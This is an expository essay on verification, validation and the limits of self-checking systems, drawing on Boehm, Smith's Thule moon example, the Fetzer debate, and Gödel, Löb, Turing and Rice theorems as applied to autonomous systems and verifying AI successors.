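# Can a Machine Validate Itself? Verification, Validation and the Limits of Self-Checking Systems

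## What verification and validation mean, and what self-checking would require

Engineers verify and validate a system before people rely on it. Verification compares the system with a written statement of what it should do, while validation compares it with what people need it to do in the place where they will use it. Engineers have traditionally done both themselves, mostly before delivery. This approach is harder to apply to autonomous systems, which choose and carry out actions without direct human control. Their surroundings change after delivery, they meet more situations than anyone can test in advance, and often no person is close enough to step in. These problems have led to interest in systems that check themselves. How far a system can do so depends on whether the task is verification or validation, and on what counts as part of the system.

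### Two questions and many definitions

The distinction is usually summarized with two questions that Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, posed in 1984. The question for verification is "am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "am I building the right product?", as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. A well-built product can still be the wrong one. In *Software Engineering*, Boehm (1979) had already described an order-processing project whose programmers structured their code very well but put too little effort into defining the top level of the system. Users found the result more error-prone and frustrating than the earlier, clumsy manual procedure.

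*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 workshop paper by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, defines the terms similarly for autonomous systems. Verification aims to ensure that a system matches its requirements, and if those requirements are mathematical, engineers can try to prove the match. Validation confirms that the finished system behaves as intended once it is active in its target environment, and often involves outside parties such as regulators and customers. NASA's guidance for its engineers adds that verification tests generally take place in a controlled environment and refer back to an approved set of requirements, while validation tests put the product in realistic or simulated conditions with typical users.

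Other sources use the terms much less consistently. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), the international standard vocabulary for the field, lists four definitions of verification and five of validation. One definition of validation, an evaluation of whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", is close to the leading definition of verification. In Boehm's own formal definition, as reproduced in UC Irvine's course slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), validation likewise ensures "compliance with software requirements". This is narrower than "the right product", because a product can comply with requirements that are wrong.

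Armstrong (2011), in *Validation*, compared several American guides and found that they divide the work of verification and validation differently. A 2006 Federal Aviation Administration manual limits validation to checking whether the requirements are correct and complete. A Department of Health and Human Services guide defines it as a product's conformity with client requirements. Armstrong also asked systems engineering students how they would reduce validation risks. Most proposed extra testing against the specification, and few proposed visiting the site or showing users a prototype. These are a teacher's observations rather than a survey, but they suggest that the confusion also affects practice.

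Anyone who uses "validation" to mean conformity with written requirements can truthfully advertise a machine that validates itself, even though the machine only verifies that it meets those requirements.

### Terms

From here on, a *requirement* is what the people a system serves need from it, whether or not anyone has written it down correctly. A *specification* is the written statement of required behaviour. *Verification* is checking that a system meets its specification, and *validation* is checking that it does what people need where they use it. Many engineers also call the written items "requirements", as several of the definitions above do. This report's meaning is closer to what ISO/IEC/IEEE call a user need, which is something a user must have to achieve an intended outcome, "implied or stated".

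A specification is only useful for verification if someone can tell whether a system meets it. Boehm's 1979 paper repeats a cautionary example from a 1961 article: "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it." No test could show that a program meets this requirement, because it doesn't define "satisfactorily".

Turning a requirement into a testable specification can take several steps. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that must have fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. Measuring that rate before release would mean running unverified vehicles for a very long time. For conventional systems, engineers therefore derive reliability figures for the sensors, actuators and control system that together should deliver the required level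 of safety. The paper calls for research on how to verify that such a derivation is correct and complete. If it is wrong, a vehicle can pass every test against its specification and still have too many accidents.

A *checker* is any program, device or person that judges a system or its output. An *oracle* is the source the checker uses to tell right behaviour from wrong. The term comes from software testing. In a 1981 passage reproduced on the testing blog DevelopSense, William Howden wrote that testing requires "an external mechanism" against which to check output, which could be tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as distinguishing, for a given input, the correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour. Where no one has automated the oracle,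 a human has to decide whether the behaviour is correct. Much of the trouble with self-checking comes from the easily overlooked difference between checker and oracle, because a checker can be free of faults and still return the wrong verdict if its oracle is wrong.

*Certification* is an outside body's finding that a system complies with the rules for its use. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a legal rather than a scientific assessment. The 2018 paper adds that a certificate does not guarantee safety, only that a system legally counts as "safe enough". Self-certification is a system's own check, during operation, that it is still within the limits under which an outside body certified it. This check does not produce a certificate.

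### A robot that keeps its distance

A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels along city pavements. The requirement is that it must not endanger people, and the specification sets a minimum distance of 5 metres from every detected person. A program called a detector finds people in camera images and estimates where they are, and the robot steers by the detector's output. The robot also logs its distance to each detected person. At the end of every day, a self-check compares each logged distance with 5 metres. After a month, the self-check has found no violations.

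The detector, however, misses people under umbrellas. On wet afternoons the robot has passed several of them at arm's length. The log has no entry for these encounters because the detector didn't detect anyone.

Let *P* be the set of people near the robot at some moment and *D* the set of people the detector reports. The specification requires *d*(*x*) ≥ 5 metres for every *x* in *D*, where *d*(*x*) is the distance from the robot to person *x*, but pedestrian safety depends on the robot's distance from everyone in *P*. The check doesn't cover anyone in *P* who is missing from *D*, so each miss makes it easier to pass. If the detector fails completely, *D* is empty and the log shows no violations, just as it would if the robot had detected everyone and kept its distance.

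The self-check is correct as verification, because the robot meets its specification as worded. The near misses are a failure of validation. If the engineers deleted the word "detected", the rule would cover every person in *P*, so the robot would violate its specification and the same near misses would become a failure of verification. The self-check would still miss the fault and pass, because its oracle for who is on the pavement would still be the detector.

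Leahy and colleagues discuss a rule of the same kind: "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". To verify it, engineers have to reason about how the system perceives a pedestrian, what it then decides to do, and how it carries out that decision. They may be able to do this for any one of these levels, but claims about the behaviour of the whole system have to cross between levels, which is considerably harder. The delivery robot fails only in perception, since it decides and moves correctly.

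### The factual question and the question of purpose

Validating the robot means answering two questions. The *factual question* is whether the system's picture of the world is true, which here means checking whether the detector misses people on the pavement. The *question of purpose* is whether the system applies the standard people need, which here means checking whether 5 metres is the right rule. On a narrow pavement, the rule may make the robot stop in front of every pedestrian and block the way for someone in a wheelchair, or it may push the robot into the road among cyclists. On a steep hill with a heavy load, 5 metres may be too little.

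Progress on one question does not help answer the other. Building a detector that finds everyone under an umbrella does not establish how much room a frightened child needs, and raising the limit to 7 metres does not protect people the detector misses.

The literature contains both questions but rarely separates them. One of the ISO/IEC/IEEE entries on validation puts them in a single sentence, stating that the system should "use the proper system assumptions" and satisfy user needs. Armstrong reproduces a table that sorts checks by whether they concern the requirements or the product. The table includes whether the requirements "properly represent the customer need", which is close to the question of purpose, but has no separate entry for whether the product's picture of its surroundings is accurate. That check has to fit under the broad heading of whether the product satisfies its users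 in their environment. SEBoK's *System Validation*, from an online reference work on systems engineering, describes verification as "based on truth" and validation as "based on value judgement", with the caveat that this may vary with context. This description of validation suits the question of purpose but not the factual question, since whether a woman is standing under an umbrella is a matter of fact.

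The two questions also need different oracles. For the factual question, the engineers can send someone out in the rain to count pedestrians, or fit a laser scanner and compare its readings with the robot's. This is laborious, and for a system in open surroundings it may never be complete. Leahy and colleagues say it is not clear how to verify that a system's internal abstraction of its environment matches the environment. The factual question still has a correct answer, whereas no instrument on the robot can settle the question of purpose. That evidence has to come from residents, wheelchair users and the city that must balance their claims, and they may disagree or change their minds.

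To verify itself, a robot needs a specification it can evaluate and a trustworthy record of its own behaviour. To validate itself, it would also need information about the world that is independent of the perception it is checking, and information about what people need that is independent of the rule it is checking.

### What "itself" can mean

Whether a robot can have such information depends partly on where one draws its boundary. People describe at least three different arrangements as a system checking itself.

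In the narrowest form of self-checking, the same program does the work and checks it. Programmers often write postconditions, statements that must hold when a piece of code finishes. These can serve as automated oracles, but as EPFL notes, they are then part of the system under test. The delivery robot's steering code might include a line that stops the motors whenever a planned move would bring the robot within 5 metres of anyone in *D*. This check can catch an error in the route calculation but not a person missing from *D*, because it also relies on *D*.

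In a wider arrangement, a separate component in the same system does the checking, with its own code and perhaps its own processor. A component that relies on the detector's output still has the umbrella problem, however carefully its programmers wrote it, but one with its own ultrasonic sensor may register an obstacle where the detector reports an empty pavement. Some faults show up even without a second sensor. In the 2018 paper, Fisher and colleagues describe a program that expects 20 readings a second from a sensor and can infer a malfunction when the rate drops to 10. They consider wrong data that arrives on time to be often harder to detect, though the program might recognise it if it has a description of the form the data should take. The umbrella problem is harder still, because an empty pavement is an ordinary reading that arrives on time and in the proper form.

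The boundary can also extend to a second system built from the same data or the same model. Suppose the delivery company has a server in another building review the robot's camera footage every night, using different software. If the server's detector learned from the same photographs as the robot's, and few of them contained umbrellas, it is likely to miss many of the same people, even though it looks like an outside inspector. Physical separation is weak evidence that two checkers are independent, and only measuring how much their misses overlap can show how independent they are.

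### Why learning systems blur the line

Verification requires a specification, and components that learn from examples often lack a full one. Developers use machine learning to build a person detector because they cannot write down, in terms of pixels, what a person looks like. They collect photographs, label the people in them and train a program to reproduce the labels. The labelled photographs then stand in for a specification. If the detector misses people under umbrellas, two engineers may agree about what happened but classify the failure differently. One may call it a failure of verification, because a person detector is supposed to detect persons. The other may call it a failure of validation, because the detector reproduced the labels on every test photograph, which was the only standard anyone set down, and the fault therefore lies in the choice of photographs. Without a specification,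 they have no way to settle which classification is right.

The 2020 paper by Fisher and colleagues considers extracting a model of a system's behaviour from logs of real runs and checking that model against the rules. A pass would cover only the logged runs. They add that if the system keeps learning in use, its makers are unsure of its behaviour as well as its surroundings, because it may have learned something new since the last check. Leahy and colleagues would like such a system to assess how far the changes have weakened its original verification, and perhaps to run new tests and update that verification. They concede that somebody would then have to check the part that does the re-verification.

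The factual question and the question of purpose are also harder to separate in systems trained end to end. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) describes a design for an autonomous vehicle in which perception feeds an explicit model of the surroundings, and separate functions use that model to choose goals and plan actions. An investigator can examine the model to answer the factual question and the goals to answer the question of purpose. Some companies have instead trained systems end to end, from sensor input to driving commands, and Sifakis and Harel judged that no rigorous validation techniques existed for these.

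An end-to-end delivery robot would have no explicit list of detected people, so nobody could evaluate the 5-metre rule inside it. An observer who saw it brush past a pedestrian would also have trouble saying what had gone wrong. The 2020 paper compares two speeding cars, one that has a false belief about the speed limit and one that has concluded that speeding is the best way to avoid an accident. The two look the same from the roadside, but the first needs better information, while the second may need a different rule or no change. In an end-to-end system, there may be no separate component that an investigator could inspect to tell the two cases apart.

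## The argument that a check against a model cannot judge the model

The delivery robot passes its self-check because nothing compares the detector's list with the pavement. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that every proof of a program's correctness leaves a gap of this kind. Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox and Stanford, wrote the paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. He concluded that proving the programs in missile-warning and launch systems correct should not make people feel safer.

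### Program, model and world

The argument starts with how people design programs. They first form a model of the problem by deciding which features of the world matter and leaving out the rest. The designer of a system that administers drugs might treat absorption as proportional to the patient's weight and ignore the patient's taste in music. Smith considers such omissions unavoidable, because nobody could think or act while attending to everything. But they can still cause failures. Traffic lights that detect cars by their metal, for example, often fail to respond to cyclists because a bicycle contains too little iron.

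Proving a program correct requires two descriptions written in that model's terms. The specification describes the required result, such as one milk delivery to every shop by the shortest route. The program gives the steps, such as driving four blocks north and turning right. The proof shows that any machine that follows the steps will produce the result.

Smith objects that this only compares one description with another, and either can be wrong. In his example, a program has to split a number into two factors. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification, although the programmer wanted 2 and 7. If the programmer then rules out 1 as a factor, the program can return −1 and −14 and still satisfy the revised specification. Smith thought computer scientists should call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

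The last step of the argument is that a program works on a description, but the machine running it acts on the world, including everything the designers left out; the drug, for example, enters a real body. The proof does not cover the relationship between the model and the world, and Smith held that no theory of that relationship existed. Simulation does not fill the gap, because programmers base simulations on a model too.

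Let *W* be everything the designers assume about the world, and let *S* be the specification. A correctness proof shows that if *W* holds, a machine running the program will satisfy *S*. It does not settle the factual question of whether *W* is true, or the question of purpose, which is whether *S* is what people need. In the factoring program, the error is in *S*. This difficulty is separate from the mathematical results on undecidability, because it would remain even if a computer could find a proof of every true statement of this form.

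### The moon over Thule

In Smith's main example, the error is in *W*. On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, had been in service for less than a week. Echoes from the moon appeared in one of the station's radar beams, and the system misidentified them as a possible missile threat, according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Department of Defense by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues.

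Time's article *Reaching for the Moon* says the pulses travelled about 240,000 miles to the moon and returned after 2.6 seconds. On the screens they looked like reflections from much nearer missiles. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an Air Force history of the warning system, gives the range of the scanning radars as 2,500 nautical miles. An echo from that distance takes only about 0.03 seconds. A radar works out distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. If it sends pulses in quick succession and matches each echo to the latest pulse, a very late echo will seem to come from something close. This matching is safe only if nothing far beyond the radar's range returns a strong echo.

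A proof would not have prevented the false alarm. The Air Force's 1957 requirements, as Ray summarises them, called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The summary does not mention the moon. If engineers had turned those requirements into a formal specification, they could have proved flawlessly that the program met it, and the moon would still have set off the alarm. They could also have written a stricter specification under which the system must never report an attack when there is none. To prove that the program met it, they would have needed a list in *W* of everything else that can return an echo, and the moon would have been missing from that list.

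Constructing a proof might have helped more than the proof itself. Smith grants that it forces people to state their model explicitly, and that they often find mistakes while doing so. An engineer who had to write down "nothing beyond 2,500 miles returns a strong echo" might have realized that the moon does.

Accounts differ on how people recognised the false alarm. Smith credits the common sense of an informal conference, whose members knew that the station was new, that international tension was fairly low and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Time describes a "frantic flap" with bombers waiting on runways. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, notes that officers are calm in some versions and close to panic in others, and adds that the warning came with a stated certainty of 99.9 percent. Wainstein and colleagues give the plainest and probably the safest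 account, in which the system predicted no impact points and both the air defence command and the bomber command treated the alarm as false.

The missing impact points show a limit to Smith's argument. An attack with no impact points is odd, and a program could have flagged it without any information about the moon. A model can therefore produce signs that something is wrong with it, although a machine can't conclude from the absence of such signs that its model is right. The station also lacked a separate tracking radar, which might have helped. Ray records that its designers wanted one, partly to reduce false alarms, but construction of Thule's began only that October. Engineers later changed the way the system filtered its signals so that the moon would not set it off again, which in effect added the moon to *W*.

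### Correctness, pleasantness and the judge

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar distinction between program and purpose, but he saw it as a useful division of labour. Michael Jackson's *Engineering and Software Engineering* quotes a 1989 passage in which Dijkstra describes a specification as a "firewall" between the "correctness problem" of how to design an engine that meets the specification and the "pleasantness problem" of whether such an engine is the one we would like to have. Dijkstra recommended symbol manipulation for correctness, and psychology and experiment for pleasantness.

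Jackson argues that the firewall doesn't hold. If it did, it would suggest a simple rule for self-checking, under which machines handle correctness and people handle pleasantness. But even a programmer who only has to print the first thousand primes must already know what a prime is. In a radiotherapy system, the software interacts with the machinery, the staff and the patient, so engineers cannot neatly specify its behaviour apart from theirs. Jackson calls a clean formal separation impossible, which is more than his examples establish, but they do show that engineers keep learning about the world while they work on the program. Early pendulum clocks, for example, ran fast in winter and slow in summer. Their makers couldn't restrict them to one season, so they had to invent a pendulum that compensated for temperature.

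"Pleasantness" also covers both what people want from an engine and whether the engine does it in the world. Everyone involved with Thule agreed that it should warn of missiles and nothing else. The engine was unsatisfactory because of a fact about the moon, which psychology could not have uncovered. That fact emerged through a kind of experiment, when the station was switched on and the moon rose.

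*Program Specification* (Morgan, 2020), a post to a mailing list about system safety, quotes the British computer scientist Brian Randell as writing that "systems always come in threes": the system itself, its environment and a judging system that determines whether a failure has occurred. Different judges may disagree, one judge may change its verdict over time, and a further judge may find that an earlier one failed. At Thule, the officers who assessed the warning judged the radar. If they had believed the warning, any later inquiry would have judged the officers.

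Randell's description doesn't require the judge to be human. One computer can judge another, and he says that the environment is sometimes the judge. But his scheme shows that when a system judges itself by its own model, the judge and the judged share every false assumption in *W*, so the verdict is least reliable where the model is wrong.

### The dispute over what anyone can prove

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer published a more sweeping attack on program verification in the *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal. It drew angry letters, in which some writers accused Fetzer of knowing nothing about the subject and others accused the editor of publishing something dangerous. The logician Jon Barwise described the dispute a year later in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*.

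Fetzer attacked the view, associated with the computer scientist Tony Hoare, that people can in principle deduce everything that will happen when a program runs from its text alone. He argued that people can prove things conclusively about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, which they can know only through experience and so never with certainty. He concluded that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform, and that people who sought such guarantees had little to gain and much to lose.

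Three of the letter-writers, Bevier, Young and a different Smith, replied that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter. If it did matter, they said, physical science would be impossible too. They regarded verification as a science that makes very accurate, but not mathematically certain, predictions about programs. The editor then asked Randell and his colleague John Dobson to put the dispute in perspective. They said that verification's supporters had oversold it, and that Fetzer had treated proofs as explanations of why programs are correct, when they are only evidence that certain kinds of error are absent.

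Barwise thought that the participants kept confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models, a mistake he called the "Fallacy of Identification". Every use of mathematics on the physical world depends on a fit between model and world that mathematics cannot prove, and engineers rely on such fits every day. He considered the fit unusually good for computers, because people designed them and understand them well. The replies to Fetzer succeed on this point. Fetzer was right that proofs about physical machines are not certain, but it doesn't follow that they are of little use.

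The replies weaken Smith's argument much less, because the gap he describes lies between the computer and its surroundings. Barwise himself distinguishes showing that a program carries out an algorithm from showing that the whole system does its job in the world. The second task requires a model of the environment and of the users, including their beliefs, desires and physical abilities. He called modelling a computer or the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison.

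A later correction happened to illustrate the same point. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, noticed that Barwise had quoted Hoare without the words "in any given environment". Barwise restored them and replied that they were ambiguous. If "environment" means the physical surroundings, Fetzer is right and proof is impossible. If it means a mathematical description of them, proof is possible, but it is useful only to the extent that the description is accurate.

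Peter Ladkin's *Limiting Program Verification* (1996) replies directly to Smith. Its best point is that Smith's conclusion is too general, because some programs don't rely on a simplified model of the world. A program that computes the greatest common divisor of two small numbers deals only with mathematics, so people can check that its specification is correct and then prove that the program meets it, barring hardware faults. But Ladkin calls requirements "the logical weak point" and concedes that, for systems such as the missile-warning station and the drug dispenser, people may be unable to establish exactly how well the system matches what its users intend.

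Ladkin also challenges Smith with an argument adapted from the philosopher George Berkeley. Berkeley objected to the theory that people perceive only ideas in their minds and never objects themselves, because they could then never tell whether an idea resembled its object. Ladkin argues that, in the same way, if designers could reach the world only through their model, they could never tell whether the model fitted. They evidently can tell sometimes, so they must have some direct access to the world, and could in some cases describe it in the specification without a model.

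The first half of this argument is persuasive. A self-checking machine needs some access to the world that does not pass through the model under test. The second half doesn't follow as easily for open surroundings. Everyone who worked on Thule had seen the moon, so they did not lack access, but they still left it out of the model because recognising a relevant fact once it causes trouble is much easier than listing every relevant fact beforehand.

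### Getting outside the model

A machine can gain such access by acting and observing the result, as Smith allows. His example is an industrial robot that forms a three-dimensional model of a wheel on a conveyor belt, then compares the model with the world by reaching for the wheel. If the model is wrong, the claws miss, and cameras or force sensors register the miss.

This answers part of the factual question, but Smith attaches conditions. The machine needs adequate senses, some ability to assess what it senses, the means to revise its model, and mistakes small enough to recover from. The delivery robot fails the first condition on wet afternoons. A contact sensor would register a collision with someone under an umbrella, but when the robot passes that person at arm's length, nothing happens that it can detect. A system that launches missiles fails the last condition. Smith noted that the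 American missile-defence programme of the 1980s would need an estimated ten million lines of code and would hopefully never be tested in the conditions it was designed for.

Feedback also doesn't show whether the robot has the right goal. A force sensor can detect that the claws closed on nothing, but not whether anyone wanted that wheel lifted, because a firm grip counts as success only under a standard that somebody gave the robot.

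Designers can also try to include a system's surroundings in the proof. Ladkin, who had formalised parts of the crew manual for the Airbus A320, suggests writing a system's specification as a conditional: if the operators do what the manual requires, the system will behave as stated. For equipment faults, he proposes the form "either the hardware has failed, or the condition holds". When a system goes wrong, such clauses help people decide whether to call a programmer or a repair engineer. A machine may also be able to test a written assumption while it runs. If the robot's specification assumes dry weather, the robot can stop when a rain sensor detects rain.

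Stating an assumption doesn't make it true, though, and nobody can test one that is left unstated. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use no more than 200 watts and hold half a cubic metre. The buyer is unlikely to add that it must not fling projectiles when someone opens the door. A customer may also run the refrigerator upside down, unplug it, or put a working toaster inside and complain about the temperature. People rely on common sense to fill such gaps, and the list of what they leave unsaid has no obvious end. Modelling the environment therefore answers the factual question only for the stated assumptions. It doesn't help answer the question of purpose, because *S* is still whatever the designers wrote.

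### Asking people what they want

A machine might approach the question of purpose by watching people or asking them. The delivery robot could ask pedestrians whether it had come too close. After a few hundred answers, it might have better evidence about comfortable distances than the engineers had when they chose 5 metres. Smith's argument does not rule this out.

The answers would still need interpretation. If pedestrians step aside for the robot, they may be content to let it pass or they may be afraid of it. To tell which, the robot must assume something about how behaviour relates to wishes, and that assumption belongs to another model, which may be wrong. Asking people directly avoids some of this problem, but they can only mention what occurs to them. In September 1960, an interviewer could have asked every officer in the air defence command what the new radar should do, and none of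 them might have mentioned that it should ignore the moon.

Someone also has to decide whom to ask. Smith describes a chain in which the people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes it to mean nuclear weapons, and so on, down to a technician who writes a program to tell two volts from four on an incoming wire. If "correct" means doing what was intended, it is unclear whose intention counts. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the delivery robot, since a survey of the pedestrians it meets will miss an elderly resident who has stopped going out because of it.

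When asking people works, they serve as the oracle and the robot does the checking. It can collect their answers, detect conflicts and compare its own behaviour with what they said. A machine may therefore do much of the work of validation, but the standard it checks against still comes from outside it.

### People have models too

Smith argued that people, like machines, are limited by their models. If the world is richer than any description of it, human thought is partial too, and he thought that a person with a few seconds to decide on a nuclear strike should worry us as much as a computer in the same position. People also fail to foresee things, as they did when they left out the moon.

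The officers who assessed the Thule warning also relied on a model of the world, but theirs was different from the radar's and included Khrushchev's travel plans. Information that did not come from the radar helped them, and a second machine with its own source could sometimes provide such information. The checker therefore need not be a person to answer the factual question, but its mistakes must differ from those of the system it checks.

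Ghanem (2026) reaches a similar view in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on software security, where AI models increasingly write, defend and test code. He considers the objection that people, too, learn from the same textbooks and make the same mistakes, and replies that independence depends on both the particular checker and the particular system. He expects a human reviewer's mistakes to overlap less with a model's than another model's would, but a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming an opinion may lose that advantage.

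### Finding out and deciding

Ghanem concedes this much to machines but reserves three functions for people, including authority over the specification. He argues that every automated check compares a product with a stated property, and that what the property was meant to capture "belongs to whoever the system is for". If the specification permits a harm, no check against it will find that harm, and only the owner of the requirement can settle what the specification should have been. Ghanem acknowledges that owners can be wrong, but his claim is about who is entitled to decide.

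This argument contains a claim about knowledge and a claim about entitlement, and the two need different support. The first is that a machine cannot find out whether its specification is right. This is true of a machine that consults only its own model and specification, but the claim weakens as the machine gains separate sensors, feedback from its actions and answers from the people around it. How much it weakens depends on the system and the setting, so experiments and accident reports are relevant evidence, including reports of accidents that began with a wrong requirement. Better technology could weaken the claim further.

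The claim about entitlement does not depend on what the machine knows. Suppose the delivery robot could predict perfectly how residents, wheelchair users and shopkeepers would each answer any question about pavement space. It would know that the wheelchair users want the robots off the narrow streets and that the shopkeepers want faster deliveries, but it would still have no standing to decide between them. The people who share the pavement have a right to settle the disagreement through their city, even if they would settle it less wisely than the robot.

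Ghanem presents this as an argument about design, not one derived from a theory of rights, so a reader who thinks only good outcomes matter may not accept it. His wording also leaves a gap, because the robot is "for" the delivery company and its customers, but most of the people it endangers are neither. If authority belonged only to those who buy or use a system, pedestrians would have no say in how close the robot may come to them. The claim is easier to defend if the people a system serves include everyone who has to live with it, although deciding whose interests count is then a political question.

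Entitlement can also be delegated. A city could let the robot choose any distance between 3 and 7 metres based on the width of the pavement. The robot would then be adjusting its own rule with permission, and the city would keep the power to set or withdraw the range.

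## Theorems on what a checker cannot prove about itself or about other programs

Smith's argument did not depend on limits to what computers can prove, but such limits exist. Between 1931 and 1955, logicians proved a series of theorems about what formal systems and programs cannot establish about themselves or one another. These theorems are relevant to verification, but some writers on AI make a much larger claim, citing them as evidence that nobody can show a general intelligent machine to be safe.

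### A proof of one's own consistency

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about such systems. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states that they apply to a system *F* if it is consistent, a program can generate its theorems, and it contains Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. The first theorem is that there is some statement *F* can neither prove nor refute. The second is that *F* cannot prove its own consistency.

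The second theorem is less of a limitation than it seems, because a proof in *F* that *F* is consistent would not reassure anyone who doubted *F*. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. Such a proof would even be alarming, since by Gödel's theorem a system of this strength can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

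A different system can sometimes prove that *F* is consistent. Set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, for example, but it assumes more than Peano arithmetic does, so someone who doubts Peano arithmetic has little reason to trust set theory. The theorem still allows *F* to prove facts about a program that applies *F*'s rules, such as that the program never accepts a derivation that breaks them. Engineers have verified some provers in this limited sense, partly by using the provers themselves. But *F* cannot prove that its rules never lead to a contradiction.

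### Trusting a successor

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that implies Gödel's second theorem. For any statement *A*, the statement "if *F* proves *A*, then *A*" amounts to a guarantee that *F* is reliable about *A*. Löb showed that *F* can prove this guarantee only if it can prove *A*. The theorem holds for any *F* that contains Peano arithmetic and whose theorems a program can generate.

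Gödel's result follows from Löb's theorem if we let *A* be "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if *F* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that *F* does not prove 0 = 1, so *F* is consistent. If *F* proved this statement, it would also prove 0 = 1 by Löb's theorem. A consistent *F* therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem limits what a program can prove about the safety of its own replacement. Suppose a program acts only when it has proved in *F* that the action is safe, and its next possible action is to build a faster successor that follows the same policy with the same rules. The first program can prove that the successor will act only after finding a proof in *F* that the action is safe. To conclude that the action will be safe, it must also prove that if *F* proves the action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions whose safety *F*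 can already prove directly. It would have to find each of those proofs in advance, which is the work the successor was meant to do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the "Löbian obstacle" in the title of a 2013 technical report, which *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) cites among the constraints on verifiers that check themselves.

The first program could approve a successor that uses *F* if it used a stronger system itself, with an added axiom that whatever *F* proves is true. But that successor would face the same obstacle with its own successor, so each generation would have to use weaker rules than the last. The obstacle only prevents a program from trusting all of its successor's proofs in advance. If the successor supplies a proof for each action, the first program can check that proof line by line and reach the conclusion itself.

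### Programs that judge every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt on that input. Suppose a program *D* could always decide this correctly. Someone could then write a program *G* that takes the code of any program and uses *D* to check whether that program halts when given its own code. *G* loops forever if *D* outputs yes and halts if *D* outputs no. When *G* is run on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what *D* predicts. *D* is wrong about *G*, so no such *D* can exist.

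The theorem requires *D* to stop with a correct answer every time, and it sets no limit on the time or memory of the programs that *D* checks. Anyone can still confirm that a halting program halts by running it, but waiting never confirms that a program will run forever.

The American mathematician Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs compute. If some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. The proof first assumes that a program which never answers lacks the property. For any machine and input, we can write a program that runs the machine on that input and then, if the machine halts, behaves like some program that has the property. The new program has the property exactly when the machine halts, so a checker for the property would also solve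 the halting problem. If a program that never answers has the property, the same argument works when the new program instead imitates one that lacks it. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

Neither theorem shows that a particular program is impossible to verify. For any single yes-or-no question about one program, a correct checker exists, because either a checker that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right. People may not know which, but a proof could settle that case.

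### The regress of verifiers

Even when someone finds a proof, a person or program has to check it, and that checker may contain an error. Fetzer raised this worry in his attack on program verification, and Yampolskiy builds a general thesis on it. A proof is only as trustworthy as its verifier, which needs a second verifier, which needs a third, and so on without end. Letting a verifier check itself doesn't help, since an error in it may make it report that it is correct. Yampolskiy concludes that no one can verify a proof, program or AI system with complete certainty, and that further checking only raises the probability that it is right.

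His argument is about trust and includes no formal definitions or proof. He calls unverifiability a more general result than Gödel's incompleteness, but much of that generality comes from a standard of certainty that nothing meets, including, as he admits, his own paper. A pocket calculator is also unverifiable by that standard, so the argument gives no special reason to think that AI is unsafe. He bases that conclusion on a separate claim that more capable systems are harder to predict and control, which he supports by analogy with pairs of competing quantities in physics and logic.

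He is right that more checking can raise confidence, as long as the verifiers make different mistakes. People also limit the regress by making the last verifier small. Finding a proof may take years, but a program that only checks whether each line follows from earlier ones can be short enough for people to read in full. That program, the rules it applies and the hardware it runs on form a *trusted base*, the parts that must be right for the check to be reliable.

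### What a certificate can confirm

In the preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) works out what checkable evidence can establish about programs. An AI assistant submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must decide from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules and has unlimited time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules separately: a program must never perform a forbidden operation, pictured as opening a safe; what it publishes must not depend on a secret; and it must eventually answer every request.

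A *certificate* is a finite piece of evidence that a program belongs to a category, such as the safe programs or the unsafe ones. A verifier *V*, which must always stop, checks the certificate. A rulebook *R* covers a program *p* if there is some certificate *c* for which *V*(*R*, *p*, *c*) = 1. For example, a certificate that a program opens the safe can be a single number, say 4,812, which *V* checks by running the program for that many steps. Although each check ends, the search for a certificate may never end, because even a million failed candidates don't show whether a valid one exists.

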